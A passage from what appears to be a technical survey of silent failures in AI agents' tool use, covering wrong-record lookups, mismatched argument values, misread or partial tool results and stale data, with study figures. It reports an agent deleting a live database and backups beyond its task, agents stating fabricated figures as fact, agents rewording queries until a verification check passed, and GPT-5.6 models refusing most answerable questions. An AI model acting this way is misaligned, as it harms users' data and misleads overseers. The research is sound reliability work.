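| Both matching reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One reservation and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of the two reservations, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |

Most of the earlier agents could state the count correctly when asked, yet many cancelled the reservation in front of them. They cancelled in 8.4% of the runs where they had opened the second reservation and in 73.9% of the runs where they had not. The agents chose whether to open it, so part of the gap may be because more careful agents were more likely to open it. The newest models opened the second reservation every time they saw a count of two, and then never cancelled either one.

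Better models don't help when the search gives no sign of a second match. More generally, Zhao and colleagues prove that if every lookup the agent may make returns the same results whether one record matches or two, the agent is equally likely to act before its first question in either case. Telling the agent to be careful doesn't get around this. A line limiting the agent to what the user's words authorised cut the earlier agents' rate from 54% to 9% when they saw a count, but when the search showed only the first match, the same line made them hold back about as often with one record as with two.

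A false statement from the user can also make agents more likely to act when more than one record matches. Among agents that reliably acted when only one record matched, adding "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" to the request raised the rate of acting from 65% to 78%, even though the search had just reported two.

Zhao and colleagues then looked for the same problem in tau-bench, a widely used test of simulated customer service. Its retail version gives the agent a tool that looks up a customer by name and postcode and returns the first match. The original test couldn't expose this weakness because no two of its 500 customers share both details, so they added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person making the request.

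When the tool returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account or used its payment method in 23.2% of 1,131 conversations. They never did so when the right customer came first. Claude Opus 5.5 made this error in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 sol in 7 of 40, so the newest models made it about as often as the older ones.

Listing every match eliminated these errors for the two newest models, but they completed only 2 and 9 of the 40 tasks. They usually asked for an email address, which the simulated user did not have. The earlier agents still changed the wrong account in 86 conversations when the wrong customer came first in the list. In 67 of those, the agent had first asked which account was the right one. The user often picked one of the email addresses the agent had read out, which might belong to either customer. Asking which entity the user means only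 helps if the user can give an answer that distinguishes the candidates.

A different search tool worked much better. When two customers matched, it returned neither and prompted the agent for a street address, then released an account only if the address matched. For users who knew their street and gave it truthfully, the earlier agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer. The design ensured that agents made no changes to the wrong account, since they never saw it. The completion rate did need testing, and it held up because the tool asked for a fact that distinguished the two records and that the user could easily provide. Such a tool still needs proper authentication, since anyone who knows the address could pass the check. For a launch review, the tool could ask for an equally simple fact, such as the other attendee's surname.

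Searches that return only the first match seem to be uncommon. Zhao and colleagues had a model annotate the code of 418 lookup tools and found four that clearly do this when several records share the search term, three of them from benchmarks. Among tools for real use that limit their results, about two in five don't indicate that more records exist. Nearly all of these allow at least ten results, so two matching meetings would both still appear. However, an agent can create the problem itself. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) lists as a warning sign an agent that sets the maximum number of search results to one and then treats the only result as the correct one.

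### Wrong targets in deployed systems

There is much less evidence from real use. Benchmarks provide little help, because few of them test whether an agent's evidence concerns the right entity. Lin and colleagues compared eight benchmarks, including their own, and found that four have no explicit check for this and three have a partial one.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a confirmed case from Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. On 1 August 2026 a customer in Saudi Arabia wrote that the service had taken payment for an order without confirming it, and named the restaurant. The agent looked up an order from a different restaurant, delivered three days earlier, and reported that it was complete. When the customer objected, the agent acknowledged that the customer meant another order, then showed a confirmation card for the same wrong one.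 The customer pressed "confirm", and the conversation ended with a transfer to a human before the agent had checked the right order.

Every order lookup succeeded because the order was real. The confirmation step made matters worse by presenting the wrong order to a customer who probably expected the agent to have corrected itself. The model was not the only cause, since the software that finds the current order also kept returning the old identifier. Jiang and colleagues give overall failure rates for the service's agents but no rate for wrong orders.

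A more damaging incident involved PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, recounts in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single call to Railway, its cloud provider. The agent was working on the staging system, a separate copy for testing, and assumed that the storage volume it deleted belonged only to that copy. The volume's identifier was valid and the deletion went through, but according to Crane, the live system used the same volume. The case fits the definition of an entity binding failure only loosely, since nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway later recovered the data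 and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, which gives customers time to notice when an agent has deleted the wrong thing.

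## Plausible argument values that the tool understands differently

An agent can choose the right tool and still send a value that the tool interprets differently than intended. Suppose a user in London asks to move the launch review to 3 p.m., and the calendar tool treats any time without a time zone as New York time. The agent sends `start="2026-12-10T15:00"`, and the review moves to 8 p.m. London time. A similar mismatch arises when a service uses its own term for a job title, or when the agent guesses a value the user left out.

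Once a schema enforces the format, wrong values seem to be the most common fault in arguments. In *Agent Seer*, Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026) had a model write schema-constrained calls for seven published sets of tools. Two other models graded the calls, and both found wrong values four to five times as often as the next most common argument fault. The calls belonged to invented test scenarios and never ran, so the result is only weak evidence of how often live agents pass wrong values.

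### Times and units

London is usually five hours ahead of New York, but only four for a few weeks each year, because the two countries change their clocks on different dates. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about time zones, also covers zones with offsets of 30 or 45 minutes, the date line, and the hours that clocks skip in spring and repeat in autumn. On the night the clocks go back in London, 01:30 happens twice, and a schema accepts that value even though it could refer to either time.

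*Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) breaks down 200 wrong answers from Llama3-70B, an old model, to questions about the time in two places. In 48.2% the model used the wrong offset from universal time for at least one place, and in 25.3% it mishandled daylight saving. In another 22.3% it used the right offsets but got the difference wrong. Ordinary code can do this arithmetic reliably, but the agent has to know that a conversion is needed, and the agent in the launch-review example never tried one.

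An agent can also assume the wrong unit. If a `reminder` field takes minutes and the user wants a reminder a day ahead, an agent that assumes hours writes 24, and the reminder arrives 24 minutes before the meeting. Range checks catch some of these errors. For example, the 15-minute minimum on `duration_minutes` rejects a two-hour meeting written as 2.

### Words the service does not use

*SilentProbe* studies mismatched vocabulary in the most detail. It starts with four calls to a commercial people-search service that all returned a success code and no error.

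| Seniority sent | Company size sent | People found |
|---|---|---|
| "vp" | "51,200" | 28,417 |
| "vice_president" | "51,200" | 0 |
| "vp" | "51-200" | 160,884 |
| "vp" | None | 160,884 |

This service abbreviates vice president to "vp" and writes the range from 51 to 200 employees with a comma. Its schema declares the seniority field only as a string, so "vice_president" passes the check but matches nobody. The hyphen in the third call causes a worse error. The service ignored the range and returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no range at all, and most of them work at companies of the wrong size. A careful agent might question an empty result, but this one looks valid.

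An agent can't solve this by memorising "vp". At another service in the study, "vp" itself returns nothing, and the accepted term is "executive".

A single response doesn't reveal whether the service understood the filter, so the researchers compared three calls that differ only in that filter:

1. Call C leaves the filter out.
2. Call A includes it with a valid value.
3. Call B includes it with an altered value, such as a synonym, a different separator or a change of case.

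They then compared the number of results and the first five rows.

| Outcome of call B | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The service, or a validator in front of it, rejects the call | Honest error |
| Same results as A | Normalised: the service understood the altered value |
| No results, although A has some | Silent empty result |
| Same results as C | Silent drop: the service ignored the filter |
| Anything else | Silent coercion: the service gave the value another meaning |

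In the people search, the first row of the table is call A, and "vice_president" gives a silent empty result. For the company-size filter, the last row is call C. "51-200" returns the same result as call C, so it is a silent drop.

The method can detect a dropped filter only if a valid value for that filter changes the results. The researchers excluded 42 of 135 parameters because the results were the same with and without the filter. The service may always ignore some of these filters, so the study probably undercounts silent failures. Live data also changes between calls (one count fell from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042 within two calls), so the researchers sent each base call twice to measure the drift.

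The study scored 219 altered calls on 71 parameters from 27 vendors. Excluding values that services normalised, none of the 111 cases where the schema had a machine-checkable constraint (a list of values, a pattern, a format or a range) failed silently. Where the constraint appeared only in prose, 44 of 61 cases failed silently.

The first of these results was almost guaranteed, because all the calls went through Monid, a commercial intermediary that gives customers one connection to many vendors, and Monid's validator rejected 110 of the 111 before they reached a vendor. The zero therefore reflects Monid's validation and doesn't show that vendors with stricter schemas handle bad values better. The 44 in 61 is more informative, since those calls passed validation and the vendors then mishandled them. But it isn't a rate for services in general, because the sample covers cheap, read-only services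 that Monid offers, several altered values often tested the same parameter, and the researchers are affiliated with Monid. The paper's breakdown by vendor also adds up to 254 outcomes instead of 219, although it too contains no silent failure under a machine-checkable constraint.

To see how often schemas lack such constraints, the researchers audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions. Only 15.2% declared any machine-checkable constraint, and 7.5% listed the permitted values. Some of the other 84.8% need no constraint, because a search phrase or a person's name can be almost anything. A better sign of risk is that 40.1% of the API descriptions stated at least one rule in prose that the schema left out. Permitted values were given only in prose for 0.3% of parameters in the public descriptions, compared with 2.4% in Monid's own catalogue. The researchers suggest this is because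 public descriptions are often generated from source code that already lists the values, while people write descriptions for agents by hand.

### What agents do with an empty result

*SilentProbe* then gave twelve models from eight families ordinary requests, such as finding information security staff at US companies. The department field accepts 18 terms, but its description gave only one as an example, "executive". The models sent a term that the service didn't accept in all 88 attempts. On two other fields, whose descriptions covered the accepted terms, they failed in only 9 of 178 attempts. For example, when asked for people with a "verified" email address, they sent the service's own term, "valid", all 23 times. The researchers had picked requests whose everyday wording the service doesn't accept, so the 88 failures show how reliably models fail on such requests, not how often agents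 encounter them.

Next the researchers fed real responses back to the models and let them continue for up to four turns. Of 192 runs, 94 ended on an empty result, including 11 (12% of the 94) in which the model had tried another value. The final answer falsely said there were no matches in 41% of cases, 28% without any hedge. One answer read, "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In 12% of cases, the final answer included a made-up figure, such as five to seven million engineers. Most answers included some caution, but a user who reads that the database may be incomplete still doesn't learn that the search used the wrong word.

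The models looking for security staff could not have found the accepted term by trying synonyms. They went from "information security" to "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the service files these people under a broader department, "it". Running the search again without the filter would at least show that the database isn't empty. One model did drop the filter while looking for engineers and received 42,619,384 rows, which would be just as misleading if reported to the user as a count of engineers.

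Listing the legal values in the schema cut the failures on the department field from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. A list helps the model choose a value, and it lets a validator reject any other value with a useful message. All 113 of Monid's rejections included the field's name and its legal values, while the 14 from vendors indicated only that the input was invalid. A similar pattern appears in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), where a model was given the argument structure of each text and added labels to it. The model never entered an unlisted value in a field with listed values, but it put unsuitable labels into a free-text field for 27 of 385 arguments.

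The zero in 89 result measures whether the service could interpret the calls, not whether they matched the request. The accepted departments the researchers list include "it" and "product" but nothing for engineering, so an agent looking for engineers may choose an accepted department that contains only some of them.

### A request weakened to fit the options

A test involving cars shows this last problem more clearly. The researchers repeated the agent test with two more vendors and found no silent empty results in 355 calls. One vendor's language field listed no values, but every model sent standard codes such as "en" and "fr", which are common knowledge. The other vendor described a field as "Vehicle condition: used or new." The field also accepts "cpo", for certified pre-owned, a used car that has passed a maker's or dealer's inspection. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models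 sent "used" in all 23 calls. The service returned 21 plausible cars and no error.

*SilentProbe* calls this a semantic downgrade. The three-call comparison cannot detect it, because "used" is a valid value that the service interprets correctly. Only a check that compares the value with the user's request for certified cars could catch it. With "cpo" in a machine-readable list, downgrades at these two vendors fell from 23 of 179 calls to 0 of 176.

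A complete list doesn't help if the tool has no option that fits. The calendar in the running example allows a `visibility` of "public" or "private". If the user wants the review visible to the launch team only, the agent has to pick one of the two or leave the field out, and any choice may be wrong. If the agent reports the downgrade ("I could only search used cars in general"), the user can still decide whether the result is good enough.

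These agent tests cover only three vendors, so they show that the silent empty result and the downgrade both happen, but not how common either is.

### Rules that appear only in descriptions

If a vocabulary written out in prose works nearly as well as a list, a developer might write better descriptions instead, though how well this works depends on the model. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, had ten model configurations sort 48 short workplace messages into four categories with made-up names, so the models had to rely on the definitions. When the definitions were in the schema's descriptions, accuracy ranged from 53.75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 100% for several configurations, including GPT-5.5. Moving the same text to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 77.1% to 89.6% and left most of the others about the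 same.

Outdated schema descriptions can also cause errors. When Lin put correct definitions in the prompt and shuffled ones in the schema, the score of GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning fell from 100% to 73.3%, and that of Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5% to 7.1%. An agent faces a similar conflict when its prompt gives times in London but its calendar schema still mentions New York. In Lin's tests, adding a required reasoning field before the answer helped more than moving the definitions did, raising scores by 15 to 24 points wherever a model had room to improve.

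Skripko (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models*, tested whether models follow format rules that appear only in a parameter's description. No model, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, passed more than 80% of the 750 cases. Those two models are now well behind the best. Many of the rules were odd, such as requiring a set number of commas, and the models were instructed not to ask questions. The test therefore measures attention to detailed instructions more than everyday tool use.

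Documentation seems to help most when a model has no other information about the tool. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, ran nine models on 224 tasks in copies of Google Calendar, Slack, Box and Linear, with and without the relevant API documentation. The documentation raised the share of tasks completed by 7.0 points overall, and recovery from parameter errors by 21.3 points. On file-storage tasks that needed a part of Box newer than most of the models' training data, scores rose by 19.0 points, compared with 3.4 on the other Box tasks. This is consistent with the language codes above, which the models got right without a description.

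### Guessed defaults and invented details

Sometimes the agent passes a value that appears in neither the request nor the documentation. Suppose the user asks to move the 90-minute launch review and mentions only the new time. If the agent adds `duration_minutes=60` because most meetings last an hour, it cuts the review by a third. The agent could have omitted this optional field.

Some models fill in whatever fields they can see. When *SilentProbe* showed models all 20 parameters of the people search, two of them in every call filled in a field whose value they could not know, such as the code for the next page of results. Five others never did. One model put an asterisk in every field, apparently as a wildcard, though the schema doesn't mention wildcards. *SilentProbe* then showed the models only the three parameters that mattered, so that this habit would not distort the test. *Mitigating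 Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* found that when the model already had the right endpoint (the address and method of the operation), retrieved API documentation lowered correctness by 3% on average because it encouraged unnecessary arguments.

Agents less often make up fields that aren't in the schema. *HALLPERM*, by Alam, Ahad and colleagues, found risky undocumented parameters in only 0.78% of 768 runs.

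Agents are more likely to send a plausible but wrong value when the request is missing information. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) took 600 runs from each of four older models, removed either the first or the last parameter value from the user's request and ran the agents again. In 42% to 59% of cases, the agent sent a value that departed from the original task. Adding irrelevant information to the request instead led to such values in 4% to 21% of cases. For three of the models, at least 95% of the API calls still succeeded after the removal, so most of these guesses raised no error. In the paper's example, the request is about Australia and the tool expects a country code. The tool rejects "Australia", which gives the agent a chance to correct itself, but it accepts "US" and returns results for the wrong country.

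*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, describes an earlier study in which models also tended to make up plausible values when they should have asked. That study attributed this to models being trained to predict the next token.

Newer models still guess, though less often. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, built a test from 223 pairs of requests in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In each pair, one request is complete and the other lacks either a value (such as which stock to buy) or a tool. Seven models attempted an action that changes something on 83% to 98% of the complete requests and on 22% to 48% of the incomplete ones. Some of the attempts on incomplete requests were reasonable. A model without the tool for moving files can copy a file and delete the original. Giving credit for such workarounds, and for parts of a request that didn't depend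 on the missing value or tool, raised every model's accuracy by three to five points.

Instructions strongly affect this behaviour. A one-line instruction to act without asking questions doubled the rate at which GPT-5.4 attempted requests with a missing value, from 11.4% to 22.8%. An instruction to ask before guessing cut the rate for another model, gemma-4-31B-it, from 21.7% to 12.0%. The leaderboard never scores the turn where the information is missing. GPT-5.4's official score on that category rose from 31.5% to 45.0% with the instruction not to ask, mostly because the model stopped failing to respond on later turns. Tuning an agent to this score could therefore make it guess more.

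### Tracing a value to its source

A broader check could trace each value to its source. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, treats a value as fabricated only if it has no acceptable source. Acceptable sources include the user's words, earlier tool results, company policy, simple arithmetic and standard mappings, such as "ORD" for Chicago O'Hare. By this rule, the 60-minute duration is fabricated. But 15:00 traces directly to the user's "at 3", so the rule would miss the time-zone error. Comparing a value with its source isn't enough when the two match but the tool interprets the value differently.

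Correct values can also lack an obvious source. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that judge whether an argument is right. On a benchmark that hid nothing from the judges, they accepted correct default values 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation. The defaults were in the schema, but the user hadn't mentioned them. A judge like this that screened calls to a calendar tool would block some correct ones.

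In a second test, Ma and colleagues removed the source of the correct value from the judge's input and left a wrong value in view. They measured how often each judge scored a correct value above a wrong one, where 50% is chance. The four judges' rates fell from between 92% and nearly 100% to between 40% and 49%. Agent software often shortens long tool results in the same way to save space.

The judges did much better when a separate model first read the whole history, without seeing the proposed value, and wrote down what the value should be and why. The figure then rose to between 98% and nearly 100%. But judges also accept wrong values when passages from the history seem to support them. On another benchmark, the researchers took 59 wrong values and added passages from the history in which each value happened to appear. Three of the four judges then accepted between 28 and 49 of them. If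 the note for the launch review reads "15:00, because the user wrote 'at 3'", a judge will probably approve the call even though the meeting will be set for eight in the evening.

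## Tool results that are well formed but wrong or misread

An agent can call the right tool on the right record, with values the tool understands, and still go wrong over the result. Suppose it asks the calendar whether Thursday at three is free for the launch review. There are three ways this can fail without an error message:

- **The agent misreads correct data.** The calendar returns a list of busy periods, and the agent takes them for free ones.
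- **The computation answers another question.** The agent's query finds the hours when the user is free, but the meeting needs a time when every attendee is free.
- **The data is wrong or incomplete.** The calendar returns ten of the day's 14 events without saying that there are more, and the clash at three is among the missing four.

A check can detect a misread result by comparing the agent's statement with the tool's reply. To detect a query that doesn't match the user's request, it needs the request itself. To detect wrong data, it needs information from outside the reply, such as the result of a second query.

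### Recounting the tool's own reply

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated shop assistant that looks up a product and tells the customer there are "11 available" T-shirt options. The lookup returned correct data, but the agent miscounted the options.

AgentRx, the researchers' system for diagnosing failed runs, exposed the mistake with a short program it generated for this step. The program took the latest product reply before the agent's message, counted the variants whose `available` field was true, and detected that the total differed from the number in the message.

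A schema check can require the stock count to be a whole number of at least zero, but 11 meets that rule whatever the shop has in stock. Recounting from the tool's reply can catch a miscount that the schema check misses, because only one number is right for any given reply.

Extracting the agent's number from ordinary prose is less reliable. The program looks for a number directly before the word "available" and otherwise takes the first number in the message, so it would read "We have 3 colours and 11 options" as a claim of three. Partly because generated checks can be wrong, AgentRx treats a mismatch as evidence for a judge model, which may overrule it. Misread output accounts for a fifth to a third of failures in the study's four settings. On retail runs that failed this way, giving the judge this evidence raised its accuracy from 66.7% to 100%, but there were only eight such runs, each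 judged three times.

Long tool replies are harder for models to read. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about real replies from travel, shopping and company-filing services. The best accuracy was about 77%. As the replies grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral-large. Models also did better when the relevant record came near the end of the reply. These models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

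The researchers also had the models write a short program to extract the answer. For GPT-4o, the effect depended on the type of question:

| Question | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find one value | 1% of questions | 14% |
| List the entries that meet a condition | 26% | 8% |
| Count or combine entries | 40% | 2% |

Counting T-shirts belongs in the last row, where code helps most. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) turns this use of code into a reusable component, in which the model writes a Python function for each JSON reply and only the function's result goes back to the agent. But code can run and still give a wrong answer. GPT-4o's programs almost always ran, so Kate and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to problems such as misunderstanding the task.

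### Computations that answer another question

The analyst in Dutta and Moharir's example wants to find the region that earned the most per active customer last quarter, leaving out trial accounts. Suppose the database holds these figures for the quarter, all the accounts are active, and trial accounts pay nothing:

| Region | Revenue | Paying customers | Trial accounts | Revenue per paying customer | Revenue per account, trials included |
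|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | $900,000 | 300 | 0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| South | $600,000 | 100 | 150 | $6,000 | $2,400 |

The right answer is South. A query that compares total revenue returns North, and so does one that divides revenue by the number of accounts without excluding trial accounts. Both queries run without error and return the name of a real region. Running either one again would give the same wrong answer.

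Dutta and Moharir propose that the agent first write an "execution contract", a structured record of the tables, filters, grouping and formula it intends to use. For this question, the contract would include a filter that excludes trial accounts and a formula that divides revenue by the number of distinct customers. Ordinary code can then check whether the query contains both. The contract is part of what they call trace integrity, which requires the recorded computation to be:

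- explicit and executable;
- valid for the database's schema;
- faithful to the operations the user asked for;
- repeatable on the same data;
- consistent with the reported answer;
- open to inspection.

A contract catches a query that departs from the plan, but it can miss an error in the plan itself. If the model uses the wrong definition of "active customer", that definition will probably appear in both the contract and the query.

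In the paper's experiment with 100 database questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the query directly, after a plain-language summary of the steps, or after a contract. The trace check compared the operations in each query with those in a reference query. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts by subtraction.

| Prompt | Queries that ran | Correct answers | Passed the trace check | Correct and passed | Wrong but passed |
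|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 84 | 20 | 39 | 9 | 30 |
| Summary first | 83 | 22 | 43 | 9 | 34 |
| Contract first | 82 | 24 | 40 | 13 | 27 |

About half of the correct answers came from queries that failed the trace check. The share was lowest with a contract, at 45.8%, but its 95% confidence interval (25.6% to 67.2%) overlaps heavily with the others, so the experiment doesn't show that contracts help.

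At least two-thirds of the queries that passed the check gave a wrong answer. Some of the questions behind these queries may have had more than one reasonable interpretation, but passing the check is still poor evidence that an answer is right.

The written summaries did not reliably describe the computation. With the summary prompt, 83 queries ran, but only 67 answers were consistent with both the query and the summary. A user who reads "I excluded trial accounts" can't assume that the query excluded them.

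### Partial data that looks complete

Recounting a reply and inspecting a query both assume that the underlying data is right. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested what happens when it isn't in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four agents 30 tasks with real files and databases and introduced nine kinds of tool failure. In one run, a tool returned half of the rows in a table, and the agent reported total revenue "across all rows" as $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. A recount would not catch this error, because the returned rows do add up to $32,000.

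Agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38.3% of the runs with partial data, compared with 15.3% when the system denied them access to a file. The partial-data figure probably understates the problem, because the fault left the reply unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. A program that recomputed totals and looked for unsupported values didn't help with partial data (40.7%). An instruction to report missing data honestly didn't help either (40%), since the agents hadn't detected that anything was missing. Reasoning before acting helped somewhat, as the rate rose to 52% without it.

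Agents notice explicit errors much more easily than plausible wrong values. In Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), six models treated the failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of the 58.8% may reflect general caution.

Agents may accept a wrong result even when they know the right answer. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with altered tool results. The models repeated plausible false content in 68.0% of cases for web search, 40.1% for summaries by a second agent and 35.5% for code output. On search questions that a model could answer correctly without tools, it still adopted the false result 56.4% of the time. All 14 knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit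 the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading altered search results. Some models questioned a result in their reasoning, and stated the correct answer, before giving the user the wrong one.

### Testing one query against others

Real services also return wrong data without an error. Dip and colleagues probed 15 public research APIs and found at least one of three silent faults in 11 of them:

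- Ten ignored a plausibly misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned 2,921,148 records when the right count was 4,225, which is 691 times too many. The error at iNaturalist, which records wildlife sightings, was less obvious: 18,185 against 11,212.
- Three ignored a valid filter when its value contained a typo, much like the people-search service that ignored a company size written with a hyphen.
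- Six of the 14 they could test for page limits returned fewer records than requested, without an error.

In these probes, the request contained a mistake or exceeded a limit, but the service answered as if the request were valid. An agent working from faulty documentation would have no reason to doubt the reply.

For counts, the researchers can reveal many of these faults by checking whether the results of three queries add up. Suppose a calendar holds 40 December meetings, 12 of them with Alex. When the agent asks for the number of December meetings with Alex, the surrounding program also requests the number without Alex and the total for December, then checks that the first two counts add up to the third (12 + 28 = 40).

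| What the service does | December, with Alex | December, without Alex | Sum | All December | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 12 | 28 | 40 | 40 | Passes |
| Ignores the attendee | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 | Fails |
| Reports at most 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Fails |
| Treats "and" as "or" | 48 | 192 | 240 | 40 | Fails |
| Ignores "not" | 12 | 12 | 24 | 40 | Fails, though 12 is right |
| Counts Alexandra as Alex | 15 | 25 | 40 | 40 | Passes, though 15 is wrong |
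| Ignores the month | 20 | 180 | 200 | 200 | Passes, though 20 is wrong |

Repeating the test with the conditions swapped catches the fault in the last row. The service reports 20 meetings with Alex in December, 20 outside December and 20 in total, but the first two counts should add up to the third. Dip and colleagues therefore test every condition in the query. On the faults they designed the test for, this caught 97.2% of faulty results, compared with 88.0% when they tested only the last condition.

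Such a swap doesn't expose the Alexandra error, because every count from the service contains the same mistake. Catching it requires another source, such as the meeting records themselves.

### Warnings and enforcement

Dip and colleagues then tested what agents do with this evidence. Seven open models had to count how many records in a 400-item catalogue met two or three conditions. The researchers built six kinds of fault into the catalogue's server. The server returned only a count, so the agents couldn't inspect the records, and each fault persisted, so asking again gave the same wrong number. Without protection, the agents gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the faulty runs. The fault in this test was always present and hard to see, so the figure is not an estimate for everyday use.

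Warning the agents made little difference to the counts they reported. When a judge model was given the results of the extra queries and flagged a count as suspect, the agents still reported that count in 77.4% of flagged runs. After a plain warning from an earlier version of the test, they did so in 64.4% of warned runs. Their answers did reflect the warning. Their stated confidence averaged 0.43 after it, compared with 1.00 when there was no fault, and two in five wrong answers mentioned it. A careful reader might see the caveat, but software that extracts only the number would miss it.

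The agents did better when the prompt also let them answer that the count "cannot be determined", though the effect varied greatly between models. The results were best when the model did not make the decision.

| Response to a failed test | Wrong answers under faults | Range across models | Correct answers on clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
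| Warning, with permission not to answer | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| The program withholds the count | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

In the last row, the surrounding program handles a failed result as follows:

1. It repeats the original call once, in case the fault was temporary.
2. If the test fails again, it removes the count from the reply and tells the agent why.
3. It accepts a final answer only if the count came from a query that passed the test and had at least as many conditions as any other query in the run.
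4. After rejecting two unverified answers, it reports that the count cannot be determined.

Removing the failed count from the output matters. In a version that rejected unverified answers but left the failed count visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong, and for one model 24.8% were wrong. Agents often kept changing the query until one passed, then reported its count even though that query answered a different question.

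Newer models also benefited from protection. GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong counts in 89.4% of faulty runs without protection and in none when the program withheld failed counts. A warning alone cut Sol's rate to 11.3%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rate was slightly higher with a warning (63.2%) than without one (59.0%). When the GPT-5.6 models could run the test themselves, they gave few wrong answers, but their average accuracy on clean runs fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused to answer most questions.

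On clean runs, withholding did not reduce the open models' accuracy on average, but the program had to send about five extra queries for each filtered count. This result depends on having an exact equation. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tasks such as bookings and payments, the researchers had only rules learned from earlier clean replies. These rules can raise false alarms, so the program only warned the agent. The agent completed 52.5% of clean tasks, compared with 57.1% for a rival method.

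Withholding loses more correct answers when a fault is present. In the catalogue test, it cut correct answers under faults from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the program also blocked some counts that happened to be right. If a quarter of runs had faults, protected agents would answer 67% of questions and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while unprotected agents would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those answers wrong.

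An agent can sometimes recover if it can work out from the rejection what to change. In the test with altered filter names on nine real APIs, checking names against the published list also raised correct answers from 3.5% to 70.8%, because the agent could often find the right name and try again. Recovery was much rarer when the documentation gave the wrong date format for a valid iNaturalist filter. The program detected the problem because changing the date did not change the count. Wrong answers fell from 97.1% to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct.

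The program could also try to repair the count by calculating it another way. On the six faults the researchers had planned for, repair produced 57.3% correct answers and only 3.0% wrong ones. They then wrote six new kinds of fault and ran 216 counts through the program without a model. With repair, the program released 102 wrong counts, including 49 that it had repaired and marked as verified. When it withheld counts instead of repairing them, it released 53 wrong ones, all from faults that the equation could not detect.

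Whether repair is worth the risk depends on the harm a wrong answer does. Dip and colleagues score each method as

correct answers − λ × wrong answers,

where λ is the cost of a wrong answer relative to the value of a correct one. On the planned faults, withholding beats repair only if λ is above about 44. On the new faults, it does so once λ exceeds 0.8.

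## Acting on information that has gone out of date

An agent rescheduling a meeting with a client checks the calendar at 10:00 on Monday morning and finds Thursday at 15:00 free. It proposes that time to the client. At 11:30 a colleague books the slot for another meeting. The client accepts at 14:00, and the agent calls `move_event` without checking the calendar again. The identifier and time are valid and the calendar allows overlapping meetings, so the call succeeds and the slot is double-booked.

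A stale observation is information that was true when the agent read it and has changed by the time the agent acts on it. If the agent reads a fact F at time t₁ and acts at time t₂, the error requires that

F(t₁) = true and F(t₂) = false,

and that the action is wrong without F. If someone had already taken the slot at ten, the agent would have misread the calendar or received a wrong result, which is a different error. If the colleague only adds a note to the review's description, the record has changed but the move is still correct.

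Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) error. In the classic case, a program checks that it may open the file at a certain path, but by the time it opens that path, a different file may be there. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) applied the term to agents, which read something with one tool call and rely on it in a later one.

### Why the gap is long

An ordinary program can check a value and use it within milliseconds. An agent first has to send the value to a language model and wait for it to return the next call. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks. The time between the screenshot and the click averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, put a typical reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds.

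An agent's information can go out of date while it waits for human approval. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that propose an action, pause for approval and carry it out much later. In the paper's launch-review example, the delay is four hours.

The length matters because a longer gap gives the world more time to change. Suppose relevant changes arrive at random, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that at least one falls within a gap of g seconds is

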